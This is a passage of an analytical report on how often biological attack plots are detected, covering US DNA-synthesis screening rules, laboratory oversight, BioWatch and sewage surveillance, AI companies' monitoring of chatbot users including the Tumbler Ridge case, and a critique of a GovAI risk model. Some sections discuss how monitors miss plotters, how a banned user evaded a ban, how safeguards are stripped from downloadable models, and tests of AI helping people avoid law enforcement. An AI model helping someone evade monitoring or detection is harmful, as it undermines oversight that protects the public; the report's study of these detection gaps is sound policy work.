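A framework the United States published in April 2024 asked DNA suppliers to report suspicious orders and made screening a condition of federal research funding. An executive order of May 2025 then told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to the US health department's ASPR page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. There seems to be no public tally of how many reports suppliers made or how many led to an investigation.

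The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system, which takes full effect in October 2027. Organisations that receive federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and use a screening tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The tools' operators will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns that they can't resolve.

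The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. They must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An organisation that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

NIST will test screeners and suppliers by posing as an adversary, which may be the most useful part of the policy for estimating *d*. Repeated tests by one body, to one standard, could produce catch rates that are comparable from year to year. However, NTI notes that NIST's duties depend on available funding and that a future administration could revise the whole policy.

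Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside it. Suppliers that also serve federally funded customers may screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would require the Commerce Department to issue binding regulations, and a related bill is before the House.

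Mandatory screening of DNA orders has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it in June 2026, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers have a commercial reason to agree, because companies that screen currently compete with others that skip the expense.

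Britain has only guidance, which it published in 2024. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering a law that would require customer checks and the reporting of warning signs to the authorities. The European Commission proposed mandatory checks in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025, but they will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt the act.

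American screening rules might spread without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign manufacturers may adopt screening to keep their access to the US market. That seems plausible for large exporters, but the prospect of losing US sales would have much less effect on a company whose customers are all local.

### Laboratory oversight

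By one estimate, over 5% of US laboratories fall outside federal oversight. The figure is hard to check because no federal agency keeps a complete list of private laboratories. As with DNA orders, much of the government's control comes from its funding. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy to stop certain high-risk biological research, but acknowledged in it that stopping all such research would take a new law, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

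The 5% is not the share of plots that oversight misses. Nobody would have counted the basement in the Las Vegas ricin case or the refrigerator in East Cleveland as a laboratory. If many plotters work at home, the share of attempts outside the system could be far higher.

Supervision doesn't guarantee detection either. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters worked in a government laboratory. Inspectors mostly check licences, safety equipment and records, and a scientist with bad intentions may pass all of these checks.

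Even in supervised laboratories, trained people with good equipment can miss a serious accident. For years, the US Defense Department shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been dead to laboratories in several states and other countries, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Nobody was hiding anything, so the case is a poor guide to how long a plotter could go undetected.

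The same article argues that American interceptions of dangerous biological material have depended more on luck than on design. It mentions unlicensed laboratories that were discovered by accident, as the one in Reedley was. It also reports that border agents can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it. A seizure is a weak form of detection if agents can't identify the material.

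### Detection after release

In 2003, the US government launched BioWatch, a network of air samplers in major American cities. Staff collect the filters and test them for certain biological agents, aiming to detect an attack early enough to treat people before they fall ill.

In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information about what BioWatch could detect. By then the system had produced about 150 alarms, none of which turned out to be an attack. In many cases the samplers had correctly picked up genetic material from microbes that occur naturally in the environment, but these were still false alarms for a mayor deciding whether to hand out antibiotics to a whole city.

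By the rule of three, 150 BioWatch alarms without an attack suggest that at most about 2% of such alarms would signal a real attack. BioWatch has had no known attack to detect, so its record doesn't show how many it would miss. A long run of false alarms could also make officials slower to act on a true one.

BioWatch results can take a day or more to arrive, which may be soon enough if the agent takes several days to make people ill. The 2001 anthrax letters infected 22 people. According to Hindustan Times, about 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics after the attacks. The antibiotics may well have prevented further cases, but the first victims were already ill, so this response doesn't count towards *d*.

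Testing sewage can also find infections early, because infected people can shed a virus before they feel ill or without ever feeling ill. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London sewage although no one in the city was known to have been paralysed by it, and health officials offered children extra vaccine doses. In New York State that year, officials first learned of the virus when a man was paralysed. They then tested stored sewage and found that the virus had been there for weeks before he fell ill.

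Polio is a favourable case for this method because most infected people have no symptoms and laboratories already knew what to look for. A newer approach, metagenomic sequencing, reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it could reveal a germ that nobody had thought to test for. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends expanding sewage and air monitoring across the United States, including rural areas, because health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread.

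Suppose a sewage programme detects a new virus once one person in a thousand is infected, which means 1,000 infections in a city of a million. A programme ten times as sensitive would detect it at 100 infections. If infections double every three days, that is about ten days earlier, which could save many lives. But some of those 100 people would probably be ill already, so the more sensitive programme would reduce the harm from an attack without raising *d*.

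### How the layers combine

The earlier example with two checks extends to three or more. If the checks work independently, the share that gets past all of them is the product of the shares that get past each one:

**combined *d* = 1 − (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × (1 − *d*₃)**

If three independent checks stop 30%, 40% and 50% of attempts, 21% of attempts get past all three (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) and 79% are stopped. Each percentage must be a share of all attempts. If only 40% of attempts involve ordering DNA and a DNA check catches 72% of those, the percentage to use for that check is 29%.

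If all three checks catch the same careless people, together they stop only 50% of attempts, the same as the strongest check alone. The other 50% get through, compared with 21% if the checks are independent, so expected harm is about 2.4 times as high. In principle, each check could also catch people the others miss, so that together they stop every attempt.

The checks are more likely to catch many of the same people than to work independently of one another, because someone who gives a supplier an implausible story may also talk too much to friends and leave suspicious material lying around. They are unlikely to catch exactly the same people, because luck also plays a part. For example, a burst pipe can expose a careful plotter as easily as a careless one.

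As a middle case, suppose half of all plotters are careless and half are careful, and that the checks are independent within each group. The numbers are invented, but the averages for the three checks are still 30%, 40% and 50%.

| | Careless plotters | Careful plotters | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Second check | 65% | 15% | 40% |
| Third check | 80% | 20% | 50% |
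| All three together | 96.5% | 39% | 68% |

The combined detection rate is 68%, lower than the 79% that results from putting the averages into the formula. For careful plotters, who may also be more capable, the rate is 39%.

The overlap between checks also determines how much a new one would add. A fourth check that stopped 30% of attempts, perhaps monitoring by AI companies, would raise the total stopped from 79% to 85% if it were independent of the others, but would add nothing if it caught only people the other three already catch. A weaker check that doesn't depend on the plotter making a mistake, such as a random inspection, can therefore add more than a stronger one that does.

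## Does using an AI system make an attempt more or less likely to be caught?

AI could raise or lower the detection rate, *d*. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help leaves a record with OpenAI, the company that runs it, and OpenAI can tell the police. But AI may let a plotter work faster and with fewer accomplices, and some models run on the user's own computer, where no company can see the conversation. Nobody has measured the net effect for biological attempts.

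### What AI companies can see

ChatGPT is a hosted model, so every message passes through OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Automated systems scan conversations and account behaviour, and trained staff read whatever the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the account or ask for a more detailed investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

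According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI's safeguards include an automated monitor that flags conversations about biology and checks whether the answers are too dangerous. Human experts also watch for violations, and the company can suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact the police.

It is harder to establish how well the monitor works. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certificates, reports that the monitor blocked 98.7% of identified risky prompts in simulations. Even if that figure is right, it covers only prompts someone had already recognised as risky, and simulations can't show how real plotters behave. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside assessment of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), describes the product's safety training and monitor as moderately robust.

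An attempt can continue after a prompt is blocked, so a refusal or a ban, like a refused DNA order, adds to *d* only if it ends a real attempt and someone recognises that it did.

Stored conversations can also help the police identify a plotter's accomplices or strengthen a prosecution, but the police usually need a suspect before they can request them. OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. In the first half of 2026 it received 146, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. These requests can concern any kind of crime.

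Emergency requests are rarer. OpenAI received ten in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. We don't know what the police asked for in the other nine, so we can't tell whether OpenAI was too cautious.

### Why a flag is not a detection

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its monitor flags 90% of those 100 and 0.01% of everyone else. The monitor will produce 90 true flags and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is true.

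These numbers are invented, and they are optimistic in assuming that the monitor wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless users. Cutting that rate to 0.001% would remove about 90,000 false flags, while catching the ten plotters it missed would add only ten true ones. We therefore learn little about a monitor's usefulness from its *recall*, the share of real cases it flags, unless we also know how often it flags innocent people.

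Someone has to read the flagged conversations. At ten minutes each, 100,000 would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people, which a large company can afford. Deciding which users to report to the police is harder, and the table compares two hypothetical ways of doing it.

| | Lenient reviewers | Strict reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters reported to the police, out of 90 flagged | 72 | 36 |
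| Innocent users reported, out of 100,000 flagged | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of reports that are about real plotters | 7% | 26% |

The reviewers with the lower threshold report twice as many plotters to the police, but also ten times as many innocent people. The police then have to investigate everyone reported, and each false report might send officers to the home of a novelist or a worried parent.

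Other technology companies face the same problem. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls at a dance class, that the authorities would be "inundated" if YouTube reported all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*.

Companies can report some kinds of content in bulk. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports about child exploitation to the American organisation that collects them. But images of child abuse are illegal in themselves, while a question about growing bacteria usually isn't, so reviewers have to work out what the user intends. That can be difficult even when they can read the whole conversation. Anthropic banned the scientists in its five biological cases but could not say that any of them meant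 harm.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The best-documented case of a company flagging a future killer involved a mass shooting, not a biological attack. In February 2026, an 18-year-old shot dead eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

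O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who decided that it broke the rules but found no "credible and imminent planning". About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, according to UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The leaders decided against it. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

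The software's flag was correct, and the people who received it took it seriously. They did not tell the police because the case fell below OpenAI's threshold for doing so. In CityNews's *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI explained its high threshold by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns.

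Outside experts disagreed about the decision. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*, Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called it "a missed opportunity". Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer, warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance wing of the police.

A referral might not have prevented the shooting. The police already knew about the attacker's mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home, but the guns were later back in the house. The Southport killer was even better known to the authorities. Prevent, Britain's anti-terrorism programme, had received three referrals about him, and the inquiry found that the attack could and should have been stopped.

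The ban didn't keep the Tumbler Ridge attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found her second account only after the police released her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. A ban can make detection harder if the user moves to an unmonitored service, because the company that knew the most about them can no longer see what they are doing.

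### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its referral rules more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would tell the police. She also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police and regular reviews of its automated systems' thresholds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised publicly for not alerting the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

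O'Leary said that OpenAI would refer the attacker's account under the new rules if it discovered the account today. But the new rules affect old cases only if someone reviews them, and she didn't say whether OpenAI had gone back through its earlier bans.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027 but hasn't specified which figures the report will include.

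OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports about two cases. In one, the authorities accused a Brazilian farmer of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry, and police arrested him. His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that investigators received only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

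The other was a cyberstalking case in Florida. It appears to be the case described in bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian account of reporting by the German newspaper *Bild*. A man told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap and kill his former girlfriend. The software flagged him, an employee read the messages, and the FBI passed OpenAI's warning to local investigators. A court gave him eight years' probation.

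These cases show that a flag can lead to police action, even across a border. But both men allegedly described violence against particular people, which makes intent much easier to judge than it would be from a series of questions about laboratory work.

### How the AI use came to light

In many other cases, investigators learned about the AI use too late to help prevent the attack. The Southport Inquiry reviewed a list of more than 30 mass-casualty cases in which attackers had allegedly used AI, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. One was the January 2025 car bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel, after which investigators reported that the bomber had allegedly used ChatGPT in his planning.

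An OpenAI executive told the inquiry that the list's length was unsurprising because so many people use ChatGPT. Neither the list nor OpenAI's two examples can show how often monitoring works, because the list leaves out every plot that monitoring stopped and the examples leave out the plots that monitoring missed.

Police sometimes learn about a suspect's AI use only after they have found the suspect. British police arrested a 13-year-old boy over an alleged plan to attack a school, and investigators found that he had spent hours asking chatbots about mass shootings, according to HeadTopics' *UN Group Warns Governments on AI Radicalization Risk*. The same may be true of the Gujarat ricin case, since news reports don't attribute the tip-off to an AI company.

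### Models that nobody monitors

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a suitable computer can then run a copy, and the developer has no log of what the user asks. Police might find conversations on the computer after an arrest, but no company would have seen them before then.

Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported organisation, tested 162 hosted and downloadable AI models. HeadTopics reports that the most popular hosted models consistently refused requests about weapons and attacks, while downloadable models modified to remove their safeguards refused far less often. The group found nearly 30,000 free copies of such modified models. It also estimated that people now remove the safeguards from the most powerful new releases within three days, compared with more than three weeks in 2024.

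The evidence on whether models consistently refuse is mixed. According to HeadTopics' article on the inquiry, the same group found that ChatGPT refused only 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks. But detection depends more on whether the model is hosted or downloaded. A hosted model's operator can look into a conversation whether or not the model refused to answer, while nobody is alerted when a downloaded model refuses.

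We can't tell from the number of copies how many plotters use them. Hugging Face, the site where the group found the copies, says that downloadable models have many legitimate uses in research. A plotter may also prefer a hosted model because it is easier to use or gives better answers. If most do, monitoring could catch many of them, but those who avoid monitoring may be more careful and capable.

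Even a plotter who uses hosted models may use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on scams and other abuse, notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform or AI model. This gives several companies a chance to notice suspicious activity, but each may see too little to understand it.

### Fewer helpers

A plotter who gets advice from a chatbot may not need to recruit a chemist or ask a knowledgeable friend, either of whom might have gone to the police. Suppose that each person in a plot independently has a 10% chance of giving it away, by informing on the others or by talking too much. A group of five has a 41% chance of exposure, and someone working alone has a 10% chance. If a chatbot replaces the other four people, monitoring of its use would need about a 34% chance of detecting the plot to make up for their absence.

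A hosted chatbot may replace some of that risk, because its operator can report a user as a friend could. But a reviewer at an AI company knows much less than a friend, because the reviewer sees mostly what the user types. A friend can tell whether the person is a nurse with an exam next week or someone who has started storing chemicals in the garage.

AI might also help people conceal an attempt, and evaluators test for this separately. Righetti includes avoiding detection by law enforcement in a proposed threshold for operational help. Transformer mentions a SecureBio test about DNA screening that Anthropic used to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. Such tests measure what a model can do under test conditions, so they can't show how often a real plotter would ask for the help or whether the request would itself be flagged.

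### Adding up the effects

A worked example shows how these factors might combine. All the inputs are illustrative, including the 80% starting rate, which comes from plots with bombs and guns.

1. Without AI, outsiders stop 80% of attempts, so the odds of stopping one are 4 to 1.
2. AI halves the time an attempt takes. If the daily chance of detection stays the same, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and outsiders stop 67%.
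3. Half of the attempts involve a monitored model. The monitor flags 80% of those, and 30% of the flags lead to action that ends the attempt. Monitoring alone would therefore stop 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 12%, of attempts.
4. If monitoring works independently of the other checks, it stops 12% of the 33% that would otherwise get through. The total rises by about four percentage points, to 71%.

The detection rate has dropped from 80% to 71%, so the pass-through rate has risen from 20% to 29%. Expected harm would rise by almost half even if AI gave the plotters no other advantage. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

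| Change to the example | Share that outsiders stop |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| AI doesn't make the attempt any faster | 82% |
| AI cuts the time to a quarter | 56% |
| Every attempt involves a monitored model | 75% |
| The monitor flags every plotter who uses the model | 72% |
| Every flag leads to action that ends the attempt | 80% |
| No flag leads to action | 67% |

The answer depends most on how much AI speeds up an attempt. If AI saves no time, monitoring makes AI-assisted attempts slightly easier to stop than attempts without AI. If AI cuts the time an attempt takes to a quarter, even perfect follow-up of every flag would leave the total share detected before harm at 70%.

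It is unclear whether AI would halve the time. AI can shorten the reading and planning, but it can't make cells grow faster. If plotters attract attention mainly by what they do, not how long they take, as Kaplan supposed, finishing sooner might not help them much to avoid detection.

The best relevant experiment is reassuring, but it tested an AI model from mid-2025, and newer models may well be more helpful. Transformer describes the trial, in which 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks using either that model or the internet without AI. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the AI made no significant difference. The participants worked legally in a proper laboratory, so the trial can't show how long a secret project would take.

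Of the monitoring inputs, the share of flags that lead to action has the most room for improvement. Raising it from 30% to 100% would bring the total back to 80%, whereas perfect flagging would add only about one point. The Tumbler Ridge case also bears most directly on this input, since the software had flagged the attacker and nobody told the police. OpenAI could help outsiders estimate this share by publishing what happened after each of its referrals.

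The example also assumes that monitoring is independent of the other checks. Depending on how much they overlap, the total could be from 67% to 79%, and is probably nearer 67% if monitoring, like the other checks, mostly catches careless people.

AI could also change who makes attempts. Suppose outsiders stop 16 of 20 attempts a year, or 80%. AI then encourages another 20 people a year to try, all of them careless beginners, and outsiders stop 18 of those attempts. The detection rate rises to 85%, but six attempts a year now get through instead of four.

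## What detection rates do published risk models and forecasts assume?

Estimating expected deaths from AI test results requires an assumption about how often plotters get caught. Righetti's 2025 model for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, has no separate detection rate. It combines capture with other practical failures, such as not managing to set up a working laboratory. Among people able to make the virus, Righetti assumed that capture and these other failures together end 35% of attempts by those with doctorates in laboratory biology and 74% of attempts by everyone else.

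Some of those attempts would fail without any outsider noticing, so the implied values of *d* are lower than 35% and 74%. For example, if half of the 74% are practical failures, *d* is 37%.

### The six factors

The model covers individuals and groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and who release a virus that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti multiplies six factors:

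**expected deaths a year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalisation × escalation × damage**

He estimates four of them separately for different groups. These are his central values without any further help from AI:

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors: people who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
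| Laboratory success: could make a known virus in a proper laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Operational success: would also get past the practical obstacles, including the police | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Radicalisation: would spend at least a month trying, in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Escalation: a released virus kills at least 10,000 people | 20% | 20% | 20% |
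| Damage: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Of the 150,000 PhDs, 20% (30,000) could make a virus, and 65% of those (19,500) would get past the practical obstacles. At a rate of 0.3 attacks per million people a year, they would carry out about 0.006 attacks a year. A fifth of those would become epidemics, which gives a 0.12% annual chance of an epidemic. The other two groups bring the total to 0.15%. PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model.

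The evidence is stronger for some factors than for others. Righetti could count university degrees and look up how many people natural epidemics have killed. For escalation, he relied heavily on private conversations with experts and left out the details because they are sensitive.

Experts disagree strongly about how likely laboratory success is. Rose and colleagues, in a 2024 report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, put the chance at 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and 0–5% for novices. Replacing Righetti's 20% for PhDs with 65%, the midpoint of the range for highly skilled individuals, would raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 0.4%.

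### How Righetti chose the operational success rate

No dataset records how often people who could make a virus get past the police and other practical obstacles. Righetti looked at about ten substitutes for that rate and judged whether each was likely too high or too low.

| Comparison | Result | What he inferred about operational success |
|---|---|---|
| Four difficult steps, each with a 30% chance of error | 24% get through all four | About 25% |
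| START's plots by lone individuals or involving biological agents | 20–26% acquired a weapon | About 20% |
| Carus's terrorists with an interest in biological agents | 8 of 14 acquired one | Below 57% |
| Lone attackers who revealed details of their plans | 21–26% did | Below about 75% |
| Lone attackers' time between first preparations and arrest | More than a year for 80% | Below 50–80% |
| Terrorist attacks in Europe and the US | 25% and 11% killed someone | Above 10–30% |
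| Plots to assassinate a US president since 1945 | 2 of 32 at least injured the target | Above 6% |
| Sophisticated, high-value heists | 18 of 23 succeeded | Below 78% |
| Survey question about acquiring the necessary DNA | The median expert gave 10% or less | Above 1–10% |

Few of these comparisons measure detection. A bombing may kill nobody because the bomb was faulty. A president has far better protection than most possible targets of a biological attack, and professional thieves are probably better organised than most terrorists. Because of these differences, Righetti treated many of the results as limits rather than estimates.

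He assumed that people who reveal specifics get caught, so if about a quarter do reveal them, at most three quarters succeed. That limit could be too low, because the listener may tell nobody, as in the Las Vegas ricin case. It could also be too high, because some studies find much more leakage. In one study he cites, 76% of lone attackers leaked something, which by the same reasoning would limit success to 24%.

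The table of comparisons omits Kaplan's count of 28 stopped plots out of 35. That count measures detection more directly than most of the table's entries, although it comes from bombings and shootings. If Righetti had used it for everyone except the PhDs, he would have assumed that at most 20% get through, close to his 26%.

He concluded from this that about 20% of ordinary novices would succeed operationally, with a range of 10–60%. He then raised the figure to account for the link, discussed earlier, between laboratory skill and other abilities. He gave the PhDs an even higher rate, partly because they have more plausible reasons for their purchases.

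### A mislabelled row

Righetti labels the operational row in his summary tables "% would still be caught or otherwise stopped". Taken literally, this would mean that outsiders stop about two thirds of the PhDs and a quarter of everyone else.

His arithmetic shows that the percentages are the shares not caught. He starts with 33,000 PhDs who could succeed in the laboratory, applies 65%, and reports about 22,000 who could also succeed operationally. If 65% were the share caught, only about 12,000 would remain. The label also contradicts his reasoning, since it would mean the police catch PhDs more easily than novices.

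Righetti's number for people without a PhD also varies. It is 26% in most of the tables and 33% in the executive summary, but in the text he says he raised it to 50%. One table implies 40%, since it has 250,000 graduates who could succeed in the laboratory and 100,000 who could also succeed operationally.

Two ways of averaging may explain part of this discrepancy. Righetti's range for these groups is 10% to 70%. The ordinary midpoint is 40%, while the geometric midpoint, which suits quantities that vary by multiples, is 26%. Neither explains the 50% figure. A reader looking for the model's assumed detection rate for non-PhDs could conclude that 74%, 67%, 60% or 50% of attempts are stopped or fail.

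### Rebuilding the AI scenario

Righetti's main AI scenario depends on two hypothetical experiments. In one, access to AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In the other, graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of security experts scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

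Based on these results, he raises the model's laboratory success rate from 20% to 40% for PhDs, from 1% to 11% for graduates and to 1% for everyone else. He also doubles the radicalisation rate for the two less qualified groups, because more people may try something that has become easier. He leaves the operational rates at 65% and 26%.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
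|---|---|---|---|
| Could make a virus | 60,000 | 2.2 million | 2 million |
| Would also get past the practical obstacles | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
| Attacks a year | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.010 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.23% | 0.69% | 0.21% |

The total is about 1.1% a year, close to the 1.05% that Righetti reports from computer simulations. Most of the risk now comes from people without a PhD, so the share of them that outsiders stop matters much more than before.

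The next table changes only that share.

| Non-PhDs stopped or failing | Annual chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 80%, as in Kaplan's plots | 0.9% |
| 74%, Righetti's central value | 1.1% |
| 60% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 2.6% |

Lowering the stopped share from 90% to 50% roughly triples the risk, from 0.6% to 2.0%. The share getting through rises fivefold, but the total risk rises less because the risk from the PhDs stays the same. Without AI, the same change would raise the annual risk much less, from about 0.13% to 0.19%.

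Reading the mislabelled row literally would give 2.7%, more than twice the correct figure. Because 2.7% is within Righetti's published interval for this scenario (0.15% to about 13%), checking whether the answer looked reasonable would not have revealed the mistake.

The spread is only threefold because Righetti believes at least 10% of capable non-PhDs would get through. Detection would matter more if outsiders could stop 99% of capable people in every group, including the PhDs. The risk would then drop to about 0.04% a year.

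### The radicalisation rate matters more

Righetti's range for how many people would try is far wider. For graduates, it runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million a year, a factor of 100. The annual risk in the AI scenario would be 0.1% if the true rates for all three groups were ten times lower than his central values, and 11% if they were ten times higher.

To compare the two factors fairly, we can again keep the PhDs' values fixed and change only those of the other groups. A hundredfold change in their radicalisation rate moves the total from 0.3% to 9%, a factor of about 28. Changing their operational success rate across Righetti's full range, from 10% to 70%, moves the total from 0.6% to 2.6%, a factor of less than five.

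Righetti estimated radicalisation partly by comparing it with other rare violence, such as mass shootings, serial killings and deliberate plane crashes by pilots. He thought attempts to cause an epidemic were probably more than ten times rarer than any of these.

One of his comparisons seems to contain an arithmetic error. In the main text he gives a rate of 32 assassination plots against US presidents per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. But an average of 175 million American adults over almost 80 years is about 14 billion person-years, so 32 plots is about one per 400 million, as he states in an appendix. The rate in the main text is about 32 times too high.

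His final estimate was a judgement based on several comparisons, so correcting this one wouldn't automatically change it. But he concludes in the appendix that about one person in a billion would seriously try in a given year. His main model uses the equivalent of one in 33 million for graduates, which is 30 times as high. Reducing the rate thirtyfold for everyone except the PhDs would lower the annual risk in the AI scenario from 1.1% to about 0.3%.

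There is another reason to suspect that the main figure is too high or that most attempts go undetected. Multiplying the numbers of people by their radicalisation rates, without considering whether they could succeed, gives about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or about 80 over three decades. START's database contains only 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which a lone individual pursued a biological agent other than a toxin, and few of those people seem to have wanted an epidemic.

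Both explanations could be partly right. If there were 80 attempts, the great majority never became public, and most probably failed unnoticed when the people behind them gave up. In that case *d*, measured over all attempts, would be far below Kaplan's 80%. If there were only a handful of attempts, *d* could be much higher, but the danger would be smaller.

### Does AI leave operational success unchanged?

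Righetti keeps operational success at 26% in a scenario where AI helps people plan attacks because, according to a footnote, he expects two effects to cancel out. AI should help people with practical obstacles, but it also lets less exceptional people succeed in the laboratory, and they should be worse at everything else, including avoiding the police.

We can test this with his own numbers. He estimates that only 1% of graduates could make the virus without AI, and he gives these unusually able people a 26% chance of operational success. Suppose AI enables another 10% of graduates to make it, and they have only the 20% chance that he thought typical of novices. The average chance then drops to (1 × 26% + 10 × 20%) / 11, or 20.5%. Practical help from AI would have to raise everyone's chance by about a quarter to bring the average back to 26%.

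That is plausible, but if the able graduates had a 50% chance, as Righetti says in the text, the average would drop to about 23%, and AI would have to more than double it to restore the original figure. So whether the effects cancel depends on which of his numbers we use.

The annual risk would be about 0.9% if AI gave no practical help and 2.5% if it made everyone as good at the practical side as the PhDs. Neither extreme is likely, but Righetti's 1.1% is much closer to the lower one. The experiment that defines the scenario doesn't establish where between them the risk falls, because a panel's score for a written plan doesn't measure how often someone carrying it out would get caught.

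The overall share of people stopped rises even though neither group's rate does, as in the earlier example of careless beginners. Among people who could make the virus and would try, about 52% are stopped without AI and 70% in the AI scenario, while the number of such people rises about twelvefold.

The scenario also leaves out any new safeguards, so these figures don't account for the chance that an AI company would notice a plotter and tell the police.

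### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to make their own estimates with the model. The table gives the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Without further AI help | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic: Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic: reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
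| Deaths a year: Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Deaths a year: reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

In another scenario, AI also helps people find new viruses that could cause an epidemic. Righetti's estimate of the annual chance rises only to 1.3%, but his estimate of deaths rises to 52,000 because he assumes these viruses would be deadlier.

The main scenario in Righetti's online summary raises the annual chance from 0.1% to 0.6%. These figures match the reviewers' medians, not the estimates in his full report, so people who quote "the GovAI estimate" may be quoting different numbers.

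The reviewers' agreement is weaker support than it looks. They had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which could have drawn their answers towards his. He also chose them through convenience sampling, although he tried to include different viewpoints. The reviewers disagreed more than the medians suggest, and for several factors, some of their 90% intervals didn't overlap.

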